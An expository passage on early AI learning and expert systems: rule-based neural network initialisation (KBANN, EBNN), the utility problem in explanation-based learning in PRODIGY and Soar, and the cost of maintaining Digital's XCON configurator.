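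The difference was far larger with small training sets, where KBANN's error rate was about 20 points lower than the ordinary network's. KBANN needed only about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. So rules that were useless for classification still contained a good deal of information about which parts of the input mattered.

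In a separate test, the researchers trained on 105 sequences and tested on the one left out, repeating this for all 106 sequences. KBANN did better than the six learning programs they compared it with. It also did better than a method that the biologist O'Neill had refined by hand, although KBANN's rules came from O'Neill's paper.

KBANN's advantage didn't always last. Towell and Shavlik also tried it on splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out unneeded stretches of genetic sequence. The rules for these were sparse and recognised only 3% of one of the two types. KBANN was again about 20 points better than the ordinary network with few examples, but two points worse with the largest training set. One explanation they consider is that the rules kept the network from finding a better solution of its own. If so, a person's knowledge can make a network less accurate once there is enough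 data.

They then damaged the promoter rules on purpose, to find out which errors training could repair:

| Damage to the rules | Result after training |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant conditions added, one for every two originals | Still better than an ordinary network |
| Random extra rules added | Little effect |
| Whole rules deleted | Still better with up to 10% of the rules missing |
| Conditions reversed | Worse than an ordinary network once 30% were reversed |

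Towell and Shavlik concluded that people should include anything that might be useful, but that it is "better to say nothing than something that is absolutely false". The first part of this advice has weaker support than the second. As they acknowledge, a random extra rule would match only about one sequence in 256, so most of the added rules probably never applied.

These experiments couldn't reveal another limit, which is that training repairs a rule only when the labelled examples count against it. The pneumonia detector's labels would have supported a false rule about the hospital mark. Even with good rules about the lungs, the network could still learn to use the mark through KBANN's extra links. Towell and Shavlik expected the rules to reduce reliance on accidental patterns by directing the network to the relevant features. That seems reasonable, but training can still move the network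 away from good initial rules.

### Explanations made of slopes

Mitchell later returned to the problem with Thrun. In *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*, they used previously trained neural networks as the domain theory instead of a hand-written one, and called the method explanation-based neural network learning (EBNN).

The simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting the walls or an obstacle. It had five possible actions. For each one, a separate network had learned to predict how the robot's distance and angle to the goal and to the obstacle would change. The robot had to use these networks to learn how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.

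Learning from one attempt takes three steps. First, the program explains the attempt by running the networks through the same actions and predicting each situation from the one before. Next, it analyses the explanation by calculating how the final reward would change if an earlier situation had been slightly different. This is a slope, and because the networks consist of simple arithmetic, the program can calculate it with the chain rule. If situation s₁ led to s₂ and then to reward R,

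∂R/∂s₁ = ∂R/∂s₂ · ∂s₂/∂s₁

The second factor comes from the network for the action the robot took. Finally, the program fits its reward estimate to both the observed value and the calculated slope.

Suppose that moving forward from a distance of 4 is worth 0.5. From that value alone, the program can't estimate what the move is worth at a distance of 3. If it also knows that the slope is −0.1 per unit of distance, it can estimate 0.6 there without trying the move. If the slope for the angle to the obstacle is zero, the program can treat small changes in that angle as irrelevant. This is like dropping the colour of the box in the stacking example, except that a slope can also show that a feature matters a little. Thrun and Mitchell (1993) make the same comparison in *Integrating Inductive Neural Network Learning and Explanation-Based Learning*: the older method extracts conditions from an explanation,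 and theirs extracts derivatives.

Since the networks may be wrong, EBNN weights each explanation by how well it predicted what happened. The accuracy of one step is 1 minus the prediction error as a fraction of the largest possible error. For several steps, EBNN multiplies the accuracies. Three steps at 0.9 give 0.73, so the explanation's slope counts for 73% as much as the observed value. If one of the three falls to 0.2, the slope counts for only 16% as much.

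Mitchell and Thrun tested nine versions of the domain theory, with networks trained on between 5 and 8,192 examples per action. They measured how often the robot succeeded from new starting positions as it gained experience over about 100 attempts. Better theories produced faster learning. As the theories got worse, performance declined gradually until it matched that of a robot with no theory, so with the weighting in place, even a bad theory did little harm. The evidence is fairly limited because they averaged only three runs, in a simulation with no randomness and perfect sensors. *An approach to learning mobile robot navigation* (*Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, 1995) reports that EBNN also worked on a physical robot, which learned to find a marked object in an office in under ten minutes of operation.

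The weighting is a weak basis for correction by reasons because it measures whether an explanation predicted the right outcome, on the assumption that its slopes are then right as well. Mitchell and Thrun admit that this assumption is a rule of thumb and leave open how widely it holds. The pneumonia detector is a clear counterexample. It predicted well on X-rays from the two hospitals it was trained on, so as a domain theory it would have received a high weight there, and so would any slopes that pointed to the hospital instead of the lungs. Researchers later tried a different procedure on modern image classifiers, checking slopes against a person's statement of what matters.

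### What became of the readable rules

KBANN turns rules that a biologist can read into a trained network that, as Towell and Shavlik admit, people cannot understand. They thought this made it hard to convince experts that the network's conclusions were reliable. In other work, they tried to extract readable rules from the trained network. They also describe a penalty that keeps the weights close to their original values, which makes the network easier to interpret, but they didn't use it in the promoter experiments.

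Other programs edited the rules directly. EITHER, from Mooney's group, could add or delete rules and conditions, and the result was still a set of rules. It improved the promoter rules by 30 percentage points, but in Towell and Shavlik's comparison it was at least five points behind KBANN.

Later results suggest that most of EITHER's disadvantage came from requiring every condition in a rule to hold, not from keeping the rules readable. Mooney's group built a successor, NEITHER, that could also write rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions". On promoters it came close to KBANN's accuracy with a simpler set of rules. Another of the group's programs, RAPTURE, kept the rules and used training to adjust numerical strengths like those in MYCIN. It was slightly more accurate than KBANN. But promoters suit "M of N" rules unusually well, and the same changes might not recover as much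 accuracy in a subject without such a pattern.

Even the readable results were rules without explanations. "Any five of these six letters" is easy to check and edit, but it leaves out the bonds that make five letters enough. A biologist who knew about the bonds could supply that explanation, but none of these programs could have worked it out from the labels.

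## Why did learned rules sometimes make systems slower?

A learned rule that follows from a correct theory can still slow a program down. Before the program can use a rule, it has to check whether the rule applies, and this takes time even when the rule doesn't apply. If the program spends more time on these checks than its learned rules save, it becomes slower as it learns. Researchers call this the utility problem.

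It was an awkward finding for explanation-based learning, because most of its rules, as Dietterich had argued, had nothing to offer but speed.

### A correct rule that isn't worth checking

Steven Minton ran into the problem while building the learning component of PRODIGY, a planning program. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, stated the basic requirement: over time, the benefits of using a piece of knowledge must exceed the costs of testing whether it applies. Minton later turned this into a measure:

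utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of matching

The average saving is the time the program saves when the rule applies. The frequency of use is the share of checks in which the rule applies. Matching means comparing the rule's conditions with the current situation, which takes time at every check.

Suppose a robot is unloading 30 objects into a room with four end tables, using the earlier rule that an object is safe to stack on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5. Each time its program checks whether the rule applies, it compares all 120 pairs of objects and tables, which takes 6 milliseconds at 0.05 milliseconds a pair. If it finds a suitable pair, it avoids a proof that would have taken 200 milliseconds. But most of the load is heavy furniture, so the rule applies in only 2% of checks. Its utility is therefore 200 × 0.02 − 6, or −2 milliseconds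 per check, which makes the program two seconds slower over 1,000 checks.

A rule's utility can't be worked out without knowing what problems the program will face. This rule saves 200 milliseconds each time it applies, so anyone watching it work would probably want to keep it. That might be the right choice for a load of small boxes, where the rule's utility would be +14 milliseconds if it applied in 10% of checks.

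### What PRODIGY kept and threw away

Minton judged operationality by measured utility instead of by a fixed list of permitted terms. Zito-Wolf (1991) describes the resulting system, PRODIGY, in a review of Minton's book, *Learning Search Control Knowledge*. PRODIGY plans by making a series of choices, such as which goal to pursue next and which operation to try. Its learned rules select, reject or rank the options. It learns from failures as well as successes. If it can prove that a choice is bound to fail, it stores a rule for rejecting that choice in future.

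Newly learned rules tended to be longer than necessary, so PRODIGY first compressed them, simplifying their conditions to make them faster to check. It then monitored each rule in use and discarded it if checking it took more time than it was estimated to save. PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules.

Minton tested PRODIGY on several hundred problems in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY was consistently two to three times as fast with its learned rules as without them, and nearly as fast as with rules written by hand. Minton also found that explanation-based learning needed both compression and the utility checks to perform this well.

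The result needed a fair amount of human help. Some of the compression relied on domain-specific knowledge that somebody had to supply. Minton also arranged the training problems from easy to hard, because PRODIGY learned better rules from simple problems. Zito-Wolf adds that rules which remove options at every choice should save more as problems get larger, but that the published results did not clearly show this.

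The utility checks also had weaknesses. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, point out that PRODIGY estimated a rule's saving from a single example and then credited the rule with that amount every time it applied. It also ignored interactions between rules. If two rules steer the planner away from the same dead end, each may look valuable, but once the planner has one, the other saves nothing. Gratch and DeJong found that PRODIGY could become up to ten times slower than before learning.

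Their own system, COMPOSER, tested each new rule before adopting it. It checked whether the rule applied without acting on it, then calculated how much searching the rule would have avoided. It adopted a rule only when the evidence of a benefit reached a confidence level of 90%. After each adoption, it discarded its figures for the rules still being tested, because the newly adopted rule might have changed how useful they were.

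After 100 training problems in each of three domains, COMPOSER did better than the four methods that Gratch and DeJong compared it with. In one domain it adopted no rules, apparently because none of them helped, while three of the other methods kept a rule that took a lot of time to evaluate. COMPOSER trained more slowly, however, because it spent time checking rules on trial without getting any benefit from them. A method with stricter statistical guarantees was far slower to train and adopted no rules in the first 100 problems.

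### Small changes in the encoding

Oren Etzioni supplied one of the domains in which PRODIGY's rules did harm. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (Etzioni, 1990) argues that tiny changes in how someone encodes a task could determine whether learning helps, because PRODIGY relied on finding explanations that were not recursive. In a recursive explanation, the program proves a statement by first proving another statement of the same kind.

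Suppose a program has to prove that one block is somewhere above another. If its description of the scene lists only which block rests directly on which, the proof goes down the tower one block at a time. A rule learned from a tower of three blocks then covers only towers of that height, and the program needs more rules, each with its own checks, for towers of four and five. If an equally correct description of the same scene also lists every pair in which one block is above another, the proof takes one step and a single rule covers all heights.

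Etzioni's account may also explain why most of PRODIGY's useful rules came from failures, since explanations of success tend to be recursive, unlike explanations of failure, as Zito-Wolf notes. Etzioni later built a program that analysed a domain's definitions directly, without training examples. Etzioni (1991) reports in *STATIC* that in Minton's three domains it produced rules 26 to 77 times faster than PRODIGY did, and that these rules sped up planning by up to three times as much as PRODIGY's own. In domains this small, PRODIGY apparently didn't need examples to direct its effort.

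But avoiding recursion is not enough. When Gratch and DeJong had PRODIGY keep all its nonrecursive rules and discard the rest, it did worse than with any other method they tried. The best rules were nonrecursive, but so were many harmful ones, including the rule mainly responsible for the slowdown in the domain where COMPOSER adopted no rules.

### Fewer actions, but slower ones

The clearest measurements of the utility problem come from Soar, a system its developers hoped would become capable of general intelligence. When Soar gets stuck, it sets a subgoal. Once it has a result, it stores a new production rule, called a chunk, whose conditions are the facts the result depended on. When those conditions hold again, Soar can apply the chunk instead of solving the subgoal again. This is a form of explanation-based learning. Soar keeps every chunk it learns.

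Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured two effects of learning separately. One was the change in the number of actions that Soar's rules carried out. The other was the change in the time per action, nearly all of which should come from matching. They did this for eight tasks:

| Task | Number of actions divided by | Time per action multiplied by | Total matching time multiplied by |
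|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Two queens | 5.2 | 17 | 3.1 |
| Grid | 13.5 | 17 | 1.2 |
| Magic square | 6.6 | 25 | 4.0 |
| Syllogisms | 11.6 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| Water jugs | 9.1 | 1.8 | 0.19 |
| Farmer | 11.1 | 2.2 | 0.20 |

Learning greatly reduced the number of actions in all eight tasks. But in the first four, each action became so much slower that Soar saved little or no matching time. In the magic-square task, which involves placing numbered tiles so that every line has the same sum, Soar learned only five chunks. It then took 6.59 times fewer actions, but matching took four times as long.

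These figures cover matching alone. When Tambe and colleagues timed whole runs, the magic-square task slowed down less, from 13.92 to 18.72 seconds, and the grid task got faster. The problem was also rare. Among several dozen tasks in the history of the Soar project, the researchers found only these four that had it. But Soar could not warn a user that a new task would have the same problem.

### Why one rule can take so long to match

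How slow a chunk was to match depended more on how many ways there were to satisfy each condition than on how many conditions it had. The slow chunks had about 23 conditions on average and the fast ones had 18, which explains little of the difference in speed.

In the grid task, Soar has to get from one point to another, and every point has four neighbours. Suppose that it finds a route of four steps. The resulting chunk has roughly this form:

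IF you are at x, and x connects to y, y to z, z to w, and w to the destination, THEN move to y.

To match this rule, Soar starts with the four possible values of y. Each has four neighbours, so there are 16 combinations of y and z, 64 when w is added, and 256 complete paths. That makes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial or complete matches, which researchers call tokens. Each token takes about the same time to process, so the number of tokens is a good measure of matching time. When Soar originally solved the problem, it generated only four tokens at each step, or 16 altogether, because it had advice about which way to go. The chunk doesn't include that advice, and the matching procedure always looks for every possible match.

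In general, if each of D conditions multiplies the possibilities by B, the number of tokens is

B + B² + … + Bᴰ

This work grows exponentially with the number of conditions. A cleverer procedure can often do better, but no known procedure avoids exponential growth in every case. A rule's conditions can describe any network of connected points, and matching the rule then means finding that network inside a larger one. This problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody expects to find a method that is always fast. Tambe and colleagues tried putting the conditions in the best order, which made actions in the four problem tasks two to three times faster, but working out the order could take an hour for a single rule.

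Rules written by people can have the same fault, but a programmer who notices it can rewrite the rule or restructure the task. A program that learns by itself needs built-in protection.

### Making single rules cheaper

PRODIGY discarded bad rules. That wouldn't work in Soar, which by design can't inspect its own stored rules. Tambe and colleagues instead restricted the language in which people could describe tasks, so that each feature of an object could have only one value. For example, a description of a point on a grid had to list its neighbours above, below, left and right as four separate features, rather than list all four under the single feature "connected". Every condition then has at most one match, and the work needed to match a rule grows only in proportion to its length.

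A chunk learned this way covers a specific route, such as up, right, up, right. It produces four tokens instead of 340, but it applies only when the destination lies in that direction. Four steps can lead to 25 different points, so Soar needs 25 of these chunks to replace the old one. Matching all 25 still takes only 100 tokens. For ten-step routes, the new chunks take 1,210 tokens, while the old one takes about 1.4 million.

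With the restriction, learning cut the run time in the magic-square task from 12.62 to 2.72 seconds. Before learning, the two ways of describing the task had taken about the same time, so the encoding alone determined whether learning helped in this task. But Soar had to learn more chunks, 142 instead of 17 for the grid and 86 instead of 11 for the eight-puzzle. To obtain them, the researchers ran extra problems selected by hand to fill the gaps. People also had to describe their tasks in a less natural way. For example, a scene with three blocks became a chain in which each block pointed to the next.

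Another remedy keeps the full language and changes how the program learns. In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom argue that learning makes rules slow to match because it discards too much information. Most systems leave out the advice that guided the program's search, to make their rules more general. Learning also discards the structure of the original solution. If a program solved two parts of a problem separately and then put all the conditions in one list, the matching procedure may try every combination of the two parts.

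Kim and Rosenbloom restored this information and proved that using a learned rule would then never require more computation than the problem solving it replaced. In their grid experiments, problems took an average of 0.46 seconds without learning. Flattened rules that included the advice raised the average to 1.42 seconds, while restoring the structure lowered it to 0.34. In the magic-square task, a flattened rule generated more than eight million tokens before the system ran out of memory. The structured rules cut the time for each part of the task from 4.51 seconds to 0.50.

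These rules are somewhat more specialised than ordinary ones, though they lose less generality than rules in the restricted language. The guarantee does not ensure that a rule has positive utility. The end-table rule would easily satisfy the guarantee, since checking the rule takes 6 milliseconds and the proof takes 200, but it still wastes time if it seldom applies.

### A hundred thousand cheap rules

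A system may slow down because it has so many rules, even if each one takes little computation. Researchers call this the average growth effect. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, studied it in seven Soar systems that each learned at least 100,000 rules. Discarding rules is a poor remedy at this scale because it prevents a system from accumulating much knowledge.

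All seven systems used Rete, one of the best matching procedures available. Rete saves its partial matches, and when several rules begin with the same conditions, it matches those conditions only once. Its matching time still rose in proportion to the number of rules. When a fact changed, Rete did some work for every rule with a condition that the fact satisfied, even if the rule couldn't apply because another condition had no match. Doorenbos wrote a new version, Rete/UL, that temporarily disconnects such conditions. With 100,000 rules, it matched about a hundred times faster than Rete.

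With ordinary Rete, learning made all seven systems slower, five of them by more than a factor of ten. With Rete/UL, four of the seven became faster after learning, by factors of 1.3 to 4.3. No one had to discard any rules or describe the tasks differently. But these results cover only seven systems, and Doorenbos doubted that any procedure could guarantee fast matching for every large set of rules. A guarantee would require either a very limited rule language or advance knowledge of what the system would learn.

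The three systems that remained slower had learned their rules to classify things more accurately, which is closer to what a person wants from a correction. Some loss of speed was acceptable for them. One of them, Radar, took 32 seconds on its test problems before learning. After learning, it took 153 seconds with the improved matching and 27 minutes with ordinary Rete.

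## What did it take to keep XCON correct?

People wrote XCON's rules by hand, and keeping them correct took far more work than dealing with the program's speed, which was a smaller problem. The average computing time per order rose from 2.5 minutes in late 1979 to about 15 in August 1980, mostly because orders had become more complex and the Digital Equipment Corporation (Digital for short) had moved XCON to a slower machine.

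### Ninety parts and a thousand steps

Digital let its customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 had about 90 components, chosen from some 420 that Digital supported. Technical editors at the assembly plants had to work out where each component went, which cables joined them, and whether the customer had forgotten a part that the system needed. Digital had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program to do this.

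*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes how a rule-based program came to do the job. In December 1978, John McDermott and a colleague at Carnegie Mellon University offered to build a prototype. The researchers called the program R1 and Digital called it XCON. It takes a customer's order, adds any missing parts, and draws diagrams for the technicians who assemble the computer.

McDermott (1980), in *R1*, gives an English version of one of its rules. A unibus is a shared connection for devices such as disk drives, and a controller is the circuitry that runs them. In slightly simpler words, the rule is:

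IF the current step is assigning devices to unibus modules,
and a dual-port disk drive is unassigned,
and the type of controller the drive needs is known,
and two controllers of that type have no devices,
and the number of devices they can support is known,
THEN assign the drive to both controllers, and record that the controllers are paired and support one device each.

Like MYCIN's rule about *Bacteroides*, this XCON rule omits its reason. A reader can see what XCON will do with a dual-port drive, but not why anyone would want to connect a drive to two controllers.

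XCON applied about a thousand rules to a typical order and almost never went back to reconsider a step. McDermott had expected to need extra rules to test each partial layout and reject the bad ones. But if the rules' conditions were precise enough, the program could just apply whichever rule matched. The one exception was ordering the modules on the unibus, where it sometimes had to try several sequences. This approach saved a lot of searching, but it also left XCON with little to catch a wrong rule before the diagrams came out.

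### Where the rules came from

McDermott learned the basics of the task from a Digital engineer and two manuals, and wrote the prototype in about three months. It had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it had about half the knowledge it needed. The system had grown to 750 rules by September 1979, so the prototype had closer to a third.

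| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | McDermott built the prototype |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Experts criticised its output |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Four people rewrote the program |
| December 1980 | about 850 | Digital asked for new abilities, and users reported gaps |

XCON grew from 250 to 750 rules through a process very close to correction by reasons. McDermott ran XCON on some orders and showed the results to people who configured computers for a living. When one of them found a mistake, the two would talk until they had described the situations in which XCON's action was wrong and what it should have done instead. McDermott then found the offending rule and asked the expert which of its conditions was at fault. He either changed the rule or split it in two, so that XCON would distinguish situations it had previously treated alike.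 The conversation usually also reminded the expert of related cases, which led to several more rules.

So one criticism could lead to several rules, and the expert didn't need to know anything about programming. However, the expert had to see a mistake before remembering the knowledge that would have prevented it. For two of the subtasks, the experts swore they had told McDermott everything, and he wrote those parts as ordinary program code. They had left things out, and the code later had to be removed.

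The rewrite in early 1980 took four person-months. About 100 of the 750 rules only tested whether a subtask was finished, and XCON turned out not to need them. A new version of OPS, the language of the rules, made another 50 unnecessary. The researchers eliminated about 150 more by merging duplicates, replacing several narrow rules with one general rule, and simplifying roundabout methods. Those 150, a fifth of the old rules, existed because people had added knowledge one conversation at a time. The researchers also added 50 rules, half for new abilities and half to replace the program code. The new version could do more than the old one with two-thirds as many rules.

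XCON then grew by about 350 rules in six months. Only about 100 of these added knowledge that users had found missing. Another 100 let XCON plan where the cabinets would stand in a customer's room, and 100 let it follow special instructions for customers who ordered many near-identical systems.

The remaining 50 came from a complaint that shocked McDermott. A manager at an assembly plant said XCON was less helpful than it could be because it added missing parts to incomplete orders. Adding those parts was one of the main reasons for building XCON. When the plant received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. About 20% of orders were incomplete, and for those XCON's diagrams showed a correctly configured machine that the plant wasn't going to build yet. The researchers changed XCON to configure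 these orders a second time, leaving out any component that lacked a necessary part.

McDermott reports that the additions required almost no change to existing rules. This is good evidence that production rules were as modular as people had hoped, at least while XCON had fewer than a thousand rules.

### What the test did not predict

Digital tested XCON in October and November 1979, before the rewrite. Six experts checked its work on the 50 most recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of these were in details that human configurers didn't normally work out.

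Even if every mistake had spoiled a different order, 38 of the 50 (76%) would have been right, which meets McDermott's promise of at least 75%. But the test was a little generous, because McDermott and an engineer fixed the faults after each batch of ten orders, so later batches ran on a better program.

The experts were very impressed, and people at Digital expected XCON to reach 90% soon. Instead, between May and December 1980, the plants sent in problem reports on about 40% of the orders. An engineer examined each report and found five kinds of cause, in roughly equal numbers:

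- The database described a component incorrectly.
- A rule was wrong.
- A rule was missing.
- Someone had entered the order incorrectly.
- XCON was right and the person reporting the problem was confused.

Only two of the five concern the rules. If each report was about a different order, faulty or missing rules affected about 16% of orders and database errors another 8%. XCON would then have handled about 76% correctly, given the data it received. That matches its accuracy in the test at worst, so it had not suddenly become less accurate. McDermott thought that the 50 test orders had been a tiny sample of the possible ones, and that XCON was still "a very inexperienced configurer". The mistaken reports also took up time, because somebody had to investigate each one to find out that XCON was right.

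Getting XCON through the test had taken less than one person-year. Digital then set up a 12-person group to look after it: a manager, five people to maintain and extend the rules, three to keep the component database up to date, and three to fit the program into the company's work. The group put in 12 person-years of work each year, though part of that went into extending XCON to other computers.

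The data collectors needed no special training, because XCON kept its component descriptions apart from its rules. The five people who worked on the rules each took about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the new version of the language. According to *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), an account from inside Digital, it took about a year, with much help from Carnegie Mellon, for the group to take full responsibility. Most of the group were engineers with no background in artificial intelligence. To avoid repeating this, Digital started a training programme with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

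### Half the rules in a year

XCON had about 1,000 rules when Digital's group took over, and 2,500 by the time of Polit's article. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules after seven years. About half of them changed every year.

Changing half of XCON's 6,200 rules each year meant changing 3,100, or about 12 a day over 250 working days. The number of edits could be higher, since a maintainer may have to change the same rule more than once. The 3,100 probably included new rules, which would make up about a third of the total, since XCON had been growing by very roughly 1,000 rules a year.

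Other accounts give a similar figure, but for product knowledge rather than rules. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports Digital's estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. Product knowledge is what someone has to know about Digital's computers, and rules are one way of writing it down. The 1980 rewrite changed hundreds of rules while the computers stayed the same. A single new computer model could affect every rule that listed the models it applied to, or need only a new entry in the database.

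The two estimates may not be independent. Wright and colleagues cite a 1988 work by Judith Bachant, who also co-wrote the 1987 paper, so one estimate may be a rewording of the other.

A program like XCON needs two kinds of upkeep. The first comes from changes outside the program. When Digital brings out a new disk drive, a program with no information about it can't configure it, however well the rules are written. Better design can reduce only the second kind, which comes from the structure of the rules, as when one change in the product requires twenty changes in the program, or a repair in one place causes a regression in another.

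The closest comparison is PROSE, a system Wright and colleagues describe that configured telephone equipment for AT&T. It stored product knowledge mainly as descriptions of a valid product. For example, one type of shelf had seven slots shared by two kinds of circuit pack, and PROSE recorded that the number of packs of the first kind couldn't exceed 7 minus the number of the second. Such a statement holds throughout the configuration process, so nobody has to decide when to apply it. PROSE also detected many contradictions as soon as someone entered them, and product experts could read the descriptions with a little help.

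Even so, some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. The builders of PROSE couldn't control when products changed, and salespeople had little use for a configurator that couldn't handle a new one. This suggests that much of XCON's upkeep would have been necessary in any format. We can't tell how much, because Wright and colleagues, who believed that PROSE made each change easier, didn't report how many hours the changes took.

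### Why each change became harder

By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming more and more difficult to change. A later rule shows some of the reasons. The University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System*, a set of course notes, reproduces it from an article by two members of Digital's team, Barker and O'Connor (1989), *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*. The rule puts one type of disk drive, the RL02, into a cabinet. It has 14 conditions, which fall into four groups:

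| What the conditions do | How many | Conditions, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Limit when the rule applies | 2 | XCON is placing parts in containers; the computer is not one of five listed models |
| Pick out the parts | 7 | There is an RL02 waiting for a place, with its controller, a suitable cable, and a disk cabinet whose top space is free |
| Make other things happen first | 3 | No drive on another connection, the IDC bus, is still waiting; no RL02 with a controller nearer the processor is waiting; the unibus cabinets have no disk space left |
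| Prevent repetition | 2 | Nothing is connected to the drive yet; no disk is connected to the controller yet |

The three conditions in the third group control when the rule runs. It waits until the IDC drives have their places, but it doesn't mention the rules that place them. If a maintainer changes one of those rules so that it leaves an IDC drive without a place in some orders, the RL02 rule can no longer run for those orders. Unless another rule places them, the RL02 drives will be missing from the cabinet. The maintainer would have had no reason to look at the RL02 rule, because it is about a different drive.

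The second condition has a similar problem. When Digital introduced a new model, someone had to decide whether it belonged on the list of exceptions in this rule and in any other rule with such a list. The comments published beside the rule explain some of its conditions. For instance, the drive goes at the top of the cabinet because people need to take the disk out. But that explanation is only in the comment, so XCON couldn't use it to work out where a new drive with a removable disk should go.

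XCON also depended heavily on an ordering that did not appear in its rules. OPS checked every rule at every step. When several matched, OPS chose special cases over general ones, so a rule that had matched everything another rule had matched, and something more, took priority.

Suppose one rule puts any waiting drive in the lowest free space. It matches two items in XCON's memory, the current step and the drive. A second rule puts the drive at the top of a cabinet, and matches the step, the drive and the cabinet. When both apply, OPS chooses the second rule because its items include both of the first rule's. If a maintainer then adds a condition requiring the first rule to match a cable too, neither set of items contains the other, and the second rule loses its priority even though nobody has edited it. OPS has to choose between the rules in some other way, and may put the drive in the lowest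 space.

McDermott counted 666 rules in the 1980 version, leaving out those that only produced output, and found that each could be followed immediately by any of three others on average. That makes about 2,000 links between rules out of about 443,000 possible, or fewer than one in two hundred, so nobody had to check a new rule against all the rest. But this count covers only rules that could run one straight after the other, not all the rules that affected each other. The RL02 rule depends on what happened to the IDC drives, which may have been many steps earlier.

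McDermott saw in the early years that adding knowledge bit by bit was likely to leave XCON's rules "convoluted" and harder for a maintainer to understand. There was no alternative, since the experts remembered what they knew only when they saw mistakes. McDermott also reported that new rules fitted in easily. The two observations are compatible, because people could add a rule without touching the old ones, which left in place even those that the new rule had made redundant. McDermott expected XCON to need more than one rewrite.

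*Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) calls XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and says one of the main difficulties was that the purpose of each rule was not clearly stated. Anyone reading the RL02 rule without its comments would have to work out which conditions describe the hardware and which only keep the rule from firing too early.

### Making the implicit explicit

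Digital responded with a new rule language called RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"). Programmers using it had to state which task a rule belonged to and its role there, such as proposing a next step or ruling one out. XCON's programmers had previously expressed this through extra conditions and the preference for special cases. With the roles stated, a maintainer could look for the rules that decide between two drives without reading every rule that places drives. The products had also become too complicated for one person to know them all, so Digital divided the rules into modules to let maintainers specialise.

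When Soloway and colleagues published their assessment, Digital was still writing the new version, XCON-in-RIME. They could compare how the two versions expressed the same knowledge and judge which should be easier to change. They couldn't yet measure how long repairs would take, or how many regressions those repairs would cause, over several years of new products. They described what they were evaluating as "potential", which seems accurate. Bachant, one of the group, had also worked on RIME, so this was partly an assessment by its own developers.

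There is little later evidence. XCON had 10,129 rules by September 1988, so the new language evidently hadn't made it small. But the number of rules is a poor measure of how hard XCON was to maintain, since 10,000 rules with clear roles could be easier to maintain than 6,000 without them. According to the Auckland notes, the RL02 rule was written in a language developed from OPS5. If that language was RIME, which seems likely, explicit roles hadn't removed the need for conditions that put one drive ahead of another.

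### Was it worth the money?

Digital thought XCON was worth the cost. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, another set of course notes, reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders, its accuracy had reached 95–98%, and it was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. According to the Auckland notes, the program cost "many millions" over its life, but Digital later claimed that it saved about $40 million a year, mostly by avoiding mistakes such as a missing cable, which could hold up an installation for weeks.

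These are Digital's figures, and it isn't clear what the company was comparing XCON with. Even so, the margin for error is large. At $100,000 per person, which is probably too high for 1980, the original group of 12 cost $1.2 million a year. A group ten times as large would still have cost less than half of $25 million.

XCON's savings depended on how many orders Digital received, while its upkeep depended mostly on how many different products Digital offered and how often they changed. A company with the same catalogue but a twentieth of the orders would have needed nearly the same rules. If savings are proportional to orders, it would have saved $1.25 million a year, which would barely have paid for the original 12 people.

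### What happened to the others

XCON was unusually large. *AI memories*, an industry observer's recollections on Software Memories, says that a typical product's comfortable range was tens or hundreds of rules, and that only a few expert systems had thousands. A system with 200 rules would have had far fewer hidden dependencies than XCON, and one person might have remembered all of it.

But small systems did not necessarily last. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) traced what became of commercial expert systems catalogued in 1987. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving. The most important causes of failure seemed to be managerial: users didn't accept the system, the company couldn't keep the developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or priorities changed. Gill concluded that poor technical performance and disappointing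 returns were generally not the cause.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a more positive picture, with records of 440 systems in use. But it drew on published articles, and people are more likely to write about a system that works than about one they have switched off. An article also can't show whether a system was still running five years later. Gill's survey is much better evidence about survival because Gill went back to check.

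Gill's findings make it hard to blame the decline of expert systems on the cost of changing rules alone. Other software also needed heavy maintenance. The Butler Cox Foundation (1988) cites a 1981 survey of American businesses in which maintenance took up 50% of all programming and analysis effort, so it was fairly normal for a company to spend as much on maintaining an expert system as on developing it.

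Still, two of Gill's managerial causes are closely tied to maintenance. When a developer leaves, the damage depends on how much of the system only that person understood, which could be a great deal with rules like the one for the RL02. Digital could easily have had the same problem. In 1980 the people it had chosen to maintain XCON didn't know the language, and a university researcher who visited once a month had written most of the rules. Digital kept XCON going because it could afford a group of 12 and a year of outside help. If a smaller company had lost its only rule-writer at that stage, it might have abandoned the system while the answers were still correct, and Gill's survey would have recorded a failure to retain staff.

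## Why was expert knowledge hard to write down, and did any method cope?

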